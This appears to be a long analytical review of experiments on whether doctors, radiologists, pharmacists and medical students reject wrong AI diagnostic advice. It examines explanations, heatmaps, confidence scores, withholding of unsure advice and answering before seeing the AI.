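Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it can be sensible to trust a classification system when no other information is available. That could explain the physicians' early treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their final judgements, since they had seen the outcomes by then. The experiment provides little evidence about how a specialist handles a familiar disease, but it does suggest that medical training alone doesn't make people good at noticing when an AI is wrong.

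### Did clinicians catch the errors that lay people followed?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study led from MIT and Columbia University, seems to show a much bigger difference between professionals and the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. An image classifier made the AI's diagnoses. For some participants, a language model also explained the diagnosis, even when it was wrong.

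When lay people saw these explanations, their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points if the AI was right and fell by 21 if it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. In the article, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

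However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first choice of disease was right only 11.5% of the time. Each saw an average of 2.5 photographs with a wrong AI diagnosis. If they would have been as accurate on those as on the rest without AI, all 153 physicians together would have had only about 44 right answers that wrong advice could have changed. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have affected the accuracy figures.

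The physicians seem to have been cautious. The AI was right about 80% of the time, but with its help their first choice was right only about 33% of the time. The right disease was among their top three about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the AI's answer below their own. Because of this caution, their first choice was wrong in many cases where the AI was right.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if those participants were right only on photographs where the AI was also right. Deference was more common among students than physicians, and among people with less expertise in skin disease. Deferential lay people had been less accurate without AI than other lay people (65.8% against 72.5%). Deferential physicians had also been less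 accurate, and the researchers suggest that weaker critical thinking may be part of the reason.

The definition exaggerates the link between low skill and deference. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph. Given two photographs with wrong advice, this physician would misjudge both about 78% of the time, and the study would then count them as deferential. Less skilled people are more likely to be counted this way even if the AI has no influence on them. They may well be easier to sway, but this measure can't show by how much.

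### Paid participants and professionals at work

Lay participants may follow wrong advice not only because they lack skill but also because they have little incentive to check it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) uses this lack of incentive to explain why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. Nine of the surveyed studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Two other studies gave specialists tasks that weren't part of their work.

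The other studies that found the bias tested professionals on realistic tasks, and their evidence was much weaker. All four studies that did not find it also tested professionals on tasks from their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that lack of incentive could have caused much of the bias in earlier research.

This is a good reason not to assume that doctors will follow wrong advice as often as paid online workers do, but a weaker reason to dismiss the medical experiments. The radiologists, pathologists and breast screening readers were judging the kind of images they judge at work, and many still followed wrong advice. Studies of specialists are often too small to detect a moderate effect, so the four that found no bias may have missed one.

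The argument about incentives also makes the results of Vinas and colleagues harder to interpret. Their physicians may have behaved like the public because medical training did not protect them from wrong advice, or because they too were paid participants with little reason to try hard.

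## Whether explanations help experts reject wrong advice

Even a motivated expert has little to check when a program shows only a diagnosis. Many developers therefore add an explanation, hoping that experts will notice when the reasoning is bad. In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people reject wrong advice, and some explanations made people worse at it. In one mammography experiment, however, radiologists followed wrong advice half as often when they also saw heatmaps.

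### What the expert sees

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the program. Grad-CAM, a common way to make one, weights each pattern that the program's neural network detected in the image by how strongly that pattern raised the score for the program's answer. It then colours the places where the heavily weighted patterns occur. A heatmap can therefore show that a program relied on the wrong part of an image, but not how it interpreted the right part. If a mass on a mammogram is coloured red, the program may have interpreted its edge as the smooth border of a cyst or the ragged border of a cancer.

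Even the location a heatmap marks can be hard to interpret. The heatmaps in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* mostly highlighted the zone between a breast tumour and the surrounding tissue, whereas radiologists concentrated on features of the lesion itself. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first, and heatmaps alone did not improve their accuracy. A heatmap is also little help when the program misses a cancer, because it doesn't show whether the program analysed an uncoloured area and classified it as normal or left it out of the analysis.

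Some AI programs explain a diagnosis by drawing a box around the finding. The box narrows the search to one spot but gives no reason for the diagnosis. Others show a similar past case, such as a typical X-ray of the disease they have diagnosed. The expert can see which case the program treats as similar, but not which of the many similarities between the two chest X-rays the program relied on.

Written explanations name findings that the expert can look for, which makes them seem more informative, but they do not necessarily describe how the program reached its answer. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, for example, a separate language model wrote the explanations.

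Explanations have exposed some faulty models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients partly from whether a priest had visited. A developer who sees this knows the model could fail if the pattern of visits changed. A doctor treating one patient learns less from it. A priest's visit may really be a sign that the patient is dying, so the prediction may be right even though the model's reason for it is poor.

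The summary site Deep Paper describes a scheme for judging the answer and the explanation separately. A poor explanation reveals the mistake when the answer is wrong, but only confuses people when the answer is right. A plausible explanation for a wrong answer misleads them. Explanations therefore help people catch errors only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations.

### A model that gave its bias away

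In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could spot a biased model from its explanations. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

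Unlike most experiments with planted errors, this one measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was about 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

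The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This should have made the bias fairly obvious, but the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased advice, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

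The interval extends up to 7.2 points, almost two-thirds of the loss, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were useless, but it does rule out a full recovery. Explanations also added 1.5 points with the standard model, so any small benefit they had may not have come from exposing errors.

If clinicians had noticed the bad reasons and disregarded the advice, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%. Perhaps they didn't understand the explanations. In Michigan Medicine's version of the article, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Or the clinicians in the study may have seen that the reasons were bad and still been influenced by the AI's diagnosis, as in anchoring.

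### A box round the finding or a similar case

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They reused the eight chest X-rays and the advice from the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and again gave wrong advice on two X-rays chosen at random. Some participants saw a box around the finding, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the disease that the imaginary program had diagnosed.

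| | Box round the finding | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians did clearly better with the box than with the similar case. When it was wrong, they did badly with both. Their accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the box, but that difference could easily be chance. If the decisions are treated as independent, the box could have lowered accuracy by up to 11 points or raised it by up to 6. Physicians given wrong advice did better with the box on four of the X-rays and with the similar case on the other four.

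Everyone in this experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compares advice that came with marked regions on the X-ray to advice with no explanation, but only for correct advice. In that comparison, physicians who weren't radiologists benefited from the marks.

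The Johns Hopkins researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly how much physicians agreed with the advice per second. It was higher with the box, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes may encourage people to rely on a program without verifying its answer. The warning is reasonable, but the measure also rises when people agree just as often but faster. When the advice was wrong, physicians decided about four seconds sooner with the box and weren't clearly less accurate.

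Physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. This suggests that not many of them noticed a problem in the explanation and went back to the X-ray, since doing so should have made wrong advice take noticeably longer.

The experiment also tested whether displayed confidence changed the effect of an explanation. Each piece of advice came with a random confidence level between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether it was right. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with the box than with the similar case only if the displayed confidence was below 80%, while the other physicians did so only if it was 80% or higher. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of similar cases shown with low confidence.

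However, when the stated confidence was higher, the researchers also improved the explanations by drawing tighter boxes and choosing more typical X-rays. Physicians may have responded to those differences and not to the number. The pattern also covers only correct advice, so it can't show whether a low number would help anyone reject a mistake.

Physicians did not seem aware of these influences. Neither the kind of explanation nor the confidence level significantly affected how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Asking experts which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to learn which one helps them.

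### Heatmaps that halved the following rate

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between rounds. They worked first alone, then with a BI-RADS category suggested by an AI, and finally with both the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

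The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes, so each radiologist got 60 altered suggestions in a round. Radiologists saw half of these before recording a reading and the other half afterward. The researchers counted how often radiologists followed wrong advice they saw first, and how often they dropped a correct reading because of wrong advice they saw afterward.

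| | Followed wrong advice (AI-first) | Dropped a right reading (AI-second) |
|---|---|---|
| Two least experienced radiologists, no heatmap | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Two moderately experienced radiologists, no heatmap | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| Two most experienced radiologists, no heatmap | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six, no heatmap | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| All six, with heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

The figures for the moderately experienced pair are calculated from the totals. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 20.0% of AI-first cases, the largest improvement of the three pairs. The most experienced pair still followed about one in six altered suggestions. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of experience because each group had only two radiologists, and the gap between 41.7% and 30.0% amounts to seven decisions.

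The overall benefit may also be smaller than the raw percentages suggest. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, rather than to the raw figure of 17.8%. The adjusted result for dropped readings also implies a fall to about 24%.

A bigger problem is that the heatmap round always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had used an AI that was often wrong. The month's break would have helped them forget particular images, but not necessarily what they had learned about the AI. If the researchers altered the same suggestions in both AI rounds, the radiologists had also already had a chance to disagree with each one. Another round with the AI but no heatmap would have shown how much of the improvement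 came from practice.

Testing a condition last doesn't guarantee a large improvement in it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with the conditions in the same order. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap, and the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. But there could have been a larger change on the scans where the AI was wrong, which overall accuracy wouldn't reveal, so this doesn't show that practice was unimportant in the mammography experiment.

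### Could the heatmaps have exposed the planted errors?

The mammography result is also open to doubt because the heatmaps may not have matched the altered suggestions. Suppose the model rates a mass as category 4 (suspicious) and the researchers change this to category 3 (probably benign). If they leave the heatmap unchanged, the radiologist sees a reassuring category beside a bright patch over the mass that led the model to suggest category 4. A radiologist who notices this mismatch has a clue that the suggestion is wrong.

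A real mistake would rarely leave this clue. If the model mistakes a cancer for a benign mass, the same error shapes both the suggestion and the heatmap. The heatmap might be faint, or might highlight whatever made the mass look harmless. Either way, the heatmap would match the suggestion and could make it more convincing.

How much this matters depends on how the heatmaps were made. Software often rescales heatmaps so that the most influential area of every image is bright red, even when the model has detected little. A bright patch would then be normal beside a benign category, making the mismatch harder to see. If the researchers had made new heatmaps to match the altered categories, there might have been no mismatch.

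A better test could use the other 70% of suggestions in the experiment, which were the model's own and presumably included some errors. The result would be much more persuasive if heatmaps also halved how often experts followed those errors. Accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, but that rise combines the effects of the advice, the heatmaps and practice, and does not separate right suggestions from wrong ones.

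The researchers think the experiment shows that these biases exist and can be reduced, but not how common they are in screening. That seems right, though the reduction may not apply to mistakes the model makes by itself.

### Easier to dismiss an alarm than to find a miss

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* also reports a positive result, from an experiment with a comparison group. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with either explained or unexplained AI advice. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without, a significant difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

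Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more lesions. If that figure is their sensitivity, the whole benefit came from correctly clearing more healthy patients, and specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%.

These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't directly show that the radiologists caught more of the AI's mistakes. But they fit the results of Taib and colleagues, whose readers handled false marks much better than missed cancers. A heatmap shows the spot that triggered a false alarm, but it may not show a lesion the program missed.

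### Written reasons

Image explanations mostly show experts where to look, while written explanations give reasons for the answer. If the answer is wrong, convincing reasons can do harm by leading experts to accept it.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI explanations on 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third received no explanation, a third received correct AI explanations and a third received misleading ones (EndoAI, 2026). The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

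Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm is "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct guidance. A significant loss and a non-significant gain don't establish this by themselves, because a moderate gain could easily fail to reach significance in a group of 37. The misleading explanations also steered students towards wrong answers, so the loss probably combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the reasons given for it. Only the effect of the reasons bears on whether explanations are a good idea.

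An experiment with 257 other medical students comes closer to isolating the effect of explanations. The students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, but made them worse at catching its mistakes, lowering their accuracy by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy rose by about three points.

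If knowledge protects people from wrong advice, students are easier to mislead than specialists, so neither result gives a good estimate for practising doctors. Some evidence from physicians suggests that the form of the explanation matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats of language model explanation in radiology and found that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that might explain the findings, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

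The differential diagnosis format did not suit doctors best, even though they use it all the time. One possible reason is that a list of diseases contains little to check. Step-by-step reasoning includes claims about what is visible in the image, which a radiologist can compare with the image.

### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give an influential account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not necessarily consciously. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

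Many explanations don't make an AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient as its explanation. Checking that list takes about as much work as estimating the calories from scratch, so people have little reason to do it.

Five studies with 731 online participants tested the idea, mostly using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

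The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following it was almost as much work as solving the maze.

In another version for the largest mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. But the result suggests that people readily reject wrong advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

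People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. This supports Ziadeh and Knoche's suspicion that poorly motivated participants account for some of the automation bias in the literature. It also suggests that a reviewer with a long queue and no penalty for missing an error may not use even a good explanation.

### Does the cost of checking reconcile the results?

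Differences in how easy the advice is to check explain several of these results. If Pesapane's heatmaps clashed with the altered categories, they would have made errors easy to spot, as the blue line did. A heatmap makes a false alarm easier to check than a missed lesion, which fits the result with the lung X-rays. A student who doesn't know enough to answer an exam question probably can't check an explanation of the answer either.

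Jabbour's result is harder to explain by the effort that checking takes. A heatmap that highlights bone when the question is about the lungs should be easy to recognise as a bad explanation. The clinicians may not have understood the heatmaps, which would have made checking hard for them. But if the only evidence that checking was hard is that the explanation failed, any failure could be explained this way. Testing the account would require measuring the effort separately.

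The Johns Hopkins experiment recorded how long physicians spent on the AI's advice. They spent less time when the explanation was a box on the image than when it was a similar case, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. An explanation can be quicker to read without making the answer easier to verify. The box showed physicians which shadow to look at, but they still had to decide what the shadow was, which is most of the task.

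Mazes are unusual because the path proves whether the exit is right. A path to a wrong exit always includes a visibly illegal step, so if every step is legal, the exit is right. None of the medical explanations proves its diagnosis this way. A heatmap can highlight the right spot for the wrong diagnosis, and a paragraph can describe every finding accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The account also doesn't predict what happened with the 257 students, who were worse at catching mistakes when they were given explanations. It predicts that people will, at worst, ignore an explanation that isn't worth the effort, as they seem to have done with the written directions in the maze. But a fluent paragraph about a patient's symptoms can persuade people in a way that a list of turns can't. People seem to treat such a paragraph as evidence for the answer, even when it comes from the same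 system and may contain the same mistake.

An explanation probably helps an expert reject wrong advice only if it is easy to check. It also has to contain something that would look different if the advice were wrong. By that standard, a program that cites a measurement a radiologist can repeat is more useful than one that writes a persuasive summary of the case.

Studies of AI explanations in medicine have often tested something easier than whether they help experts reject wrong advice. The systematic review that describes the neurosurgery experiment rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. High trust is of little use if people trust the explanation equally when the answer is wrong. A better experiment would use a working model's own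 mistakes and randomly assign experts to see its advice with or without the same model's explanations.

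## Whether confidence displays or a delay before advice help

Experts who can't check an AI's reasons might still benefit from a hint about which answers to doubt, such as a display of the AI's confidence in each one. Another approach is to delay the advice until experts have formed their own view. Both work by making people hesitate, so a good intervention has to reduce how often experts follow wrong advice without losing much of the benefit of right advice.

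### What a calibrated score leaves out

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right, so answers displayed with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A program that is right on 80% of all X-rays would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed 80% every time, but the score wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

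A confidence score that varies from case to case is more informative, but checkers still can't use it to spot the mistakes an AI makes with high confidence.

| Displayed confidence | X-rays | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a program gives 900 answers at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%, and these scores match how often it is right. It makes 85 mistakes, 45 of them at 95%. An expert who accepts every answer displayed at 95% and catches every mistake displayed at 60% still misses those 45, because they have the same score as the 855 right answers. Real programs' scores are often less accurate than this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

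Other programs display the probability that the patient has the disease. If 1,000 scans each get a calibrated score of 5%, 50 of those patients are ill. The score is accurate, but it discourages readers from searching carefully on the scans where the program has missed something. The low region scores in the experiment by Taib and colleagues may have reassured readers in this way.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of this. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI scored every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start (AI-first). The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own (AI-second).

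| AI score | Radiologists reported the finding, AI-first | Radiologists reported the finding, AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The AI-second group hardly ever revised an answer, so its figures are close to an unaided baseline. This group reported findings just above the threshold 15 percentage points more often than those just below it, presumably because they were easier to see. In the AI-first group the difference was 28 points, so the flag seems to account for about 13 of them. Just below the threshold, the AI-first group reported findings five points less often than the AI-second group. This is consistent with a missing flag reassuring people, but the difference could be due to chance.

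The scores were too high for these X-rays. Every flagged finding had a score of at least 60%, but a panel of experts judged only 52% of them to be present. This may be because the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed. A score calibrated on ordinary cases can mislead on difficult ones, where an expert would most want to rely on it.

### Pharmacists who saw how unsure the AI was

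In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a confidence display separately for right and wrong advice. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI and 100 without.

The AI ran its neural network 50 times on each photograph, with small random changes to the network, producing 50 probabilities. All the pharmacists saw whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. Half also saw the probabilities as a bar chart, on which widely spread bars meant that the AI's prediction was uncertain. The AI normally identified over 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images so that its advice was right for only 82 of the 100 bottles.

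| Bottle and advice | Bottles per pharmacist | Right without AI | Right with AI, no uncertainty shown | Right with AI, uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Correct drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

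The figures without AI are averages for all correct drugs and all wrong drugs.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the display protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug, but each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and the groups made 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. The result for false alarms is more informative because it draws on 240 decisions in each group, though the five-point difference could still be due to chance. The groups were also small, and the pharmacists who saw the uncertainty display were about seven years younger on average.

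There is better evidence that the display did harm. When the AI rightly advised accepting a bottle, pharmacists who saw its uncertainty accepted 94.1%, no more than without AI, while those who did not see it accepted 99.2%. The display seems to have removed the whole benefit of the most common kind of right advice. It also seems to have helped pharmacists reject wrong drugs when the AI rightly advised rejection, so it may have made them more willing to reject bottles in general.

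Whether that is a good trade depends on how common wrong bottles are. Suppose 10 bottles in 1,000 contain the wrong drug and the AI is right about all of them. At the rates in the experiment, the display would lead pharmacists to catch less than one more wrong bottle and reject about 50 more correct ones. Lester and colleagues reasonably prefer unnecessary double-checks to patients receiving the wrong drug. But a pharmacist whose doubts nearly always turn out unfounded may stop paying attention to the display.

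Other medical experiments provide less evidence about confidence displays. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a certainty display only in combination with a heatmap, and the Johns Hopkins researchers assigned confidence levels at random. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study in which medical AI with confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy more than AI without them, but higher accuracy doesn't show whether people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes.

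### Unsure advice still moves people

Advice can make experts less accurate even when they can see that the AI is unsure about it, which a confidence display is meant to prevent. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's own probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy did not improve on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure.

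One possible reason is that people treat an uncertain prediction as an opinion. A radiologist who is rightly confident that a patient is healthy might put the probability of disease at 5%. An AI prediction of 45% may mean only that the AI is uncertain, but a radiologist who raises the estimate to, say, 20% in response has made it worse.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two errors by radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a disease starts out equally likely to be present or absent, and a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist think the odds are 2 to 1 that it is present. The AI also gives odds of 2 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, the combined odds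 would be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the probability stays at 67%.

This experiment shows that experts can be swayed by an AI even when they can see that its advice is uncertain. It did not compare probabilities with plain yes-or-no advice, so it can't show whether displaying probabilities helped or hurt. It also doesn't separate right advice from wrong.

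The expert's own calibration matters too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that for each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the advice, their odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their own answer were 42% lower. Confidence protects people only if they tend to be confident when they are right. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI.

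### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

If experts can't ignore low-confidence advice, the program could withhold it. A sports medicine team in Beijing proposed this in 2023 after testing 40 clinicians, who looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without. The AI displayed its confidence, which the team had calculated from how often the AI had been right at similar scores on 2,273 earlier scans. The team warned the clinicians that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable.

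The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87% to 96%. But wrong advice still misled them, most often when the AI displayed 25% confidence, meaning its diagnosis was more likely wrong than right. Wrong advice was common at that level, so there were more chances to be misled, but clinicians who heeded the low confidence rating would have ignored the advice. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterward denied that the AI had misled them.

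The team then calculated the effect of hiding the AI's advice whenever its score, which ran from 0 (intact) to 1 (torn), fell between about 0.10 and 0.88. This would have hidden the advice on 16 of the 200 scans.

| Across 8,000 readings | All advice shown | Unsure advice hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after wrong advice | 132 | 77 | −42% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 833 | 806 | −3% |
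| All mistakes with AI | 290 | 265 | −9% |

This is an excellent result by both tests, since it prevents two-fifths of the losses with almost no downside. The nine specialists would have lost seven right answers instead of 14, and kept 37 of 40 corrections.

However, nobody read the scans under this arrangement. The team replaced clinicians' answers on the 16 scans with those they had given without AI. It also used the same readings to choose which range of scores to hide, which makes the benefit look larger than it would on new scans. Hiding a score can also influence clinicians. Those who know the rule will infer that the AI is unsure, while those who don't might assume it found nothing wrong.

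In the 77 cases where the right answer would still have been lost, the AI was more confident in its advice. No confidence score can identify these mistakes, which made up 58% of the total.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, instead used a second model to predict when the first would be wrong or unsure, so that those predictions could be withheld. They tested this on emergency department records from two hospitals. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, selective advice produced better decisions than clinicians alone. Showing all of the AI's advice might have done that too, so this comparison doesn't show that withholding some of it helped.

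This study also simulated the clinicians' responses, using fixed rules. For example, a simulated clinician accepted every warning about a patient who was elderly or took many medicines, and 20% of warnings about patients without such risk factors. The rules didn't depend on whether a warning was right, so the simulated clinicians could never notice a mistake. The study therefore can't show how hiding advice would affect people who sometimes notice mistakes.

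A more radical option is to stop combining the two judgements. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. According to a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure. This may well be better for patients on average, but it gives up human oversight of the AI's confident mistakes, because nobody would look at those cases.

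### Making people think first

The idea of delaying advice comes partly from research on cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its answer. A program can wait several seconds before showing its advice, show it only on request, or require the user to answer first. A 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues made the approach well known. Fogliato and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people relied less on the AI and performed better, but took longer. Buçinca's participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to answer first.

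Those participants were lay people, and other experiments with lay people found little or no benefit from the same change. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a later study in which guided reflection reduced overreliance in a diabetes prediction task.

In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists saw advice only when they requested it, but they still made far more errors when the advice was wrong than when it was right. No comparison group saw the advice automatically, so having to request it may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

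Fogliato's experiment tested the effect of requiring experts to answer before seeing the AI's advice. It also examined which experts were least likely to disagree with that advice.

| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have raised accuracy by four percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by two when the advice was right, though with 19 participants both differences could be chance. Even if they are real, the loss is larger in practice. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, and if that also held for these ones, radiologists who answered first would lose about two right answers per 100 findings and gain about a quarter of one.

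The AI-second radiologists rarely changed their first answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which amounted to about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to have protected them from the AI's errors partly by making them less open to any correction. Doing so didn't clearly take longer, with a median of 152 seconds per X-ray against 139 for the AI-first group.

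### Before or after the doctor's own assessment

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of the language model GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model their answers and could revise them. The model also compared its analysis with the physician's and criticised both.

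| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

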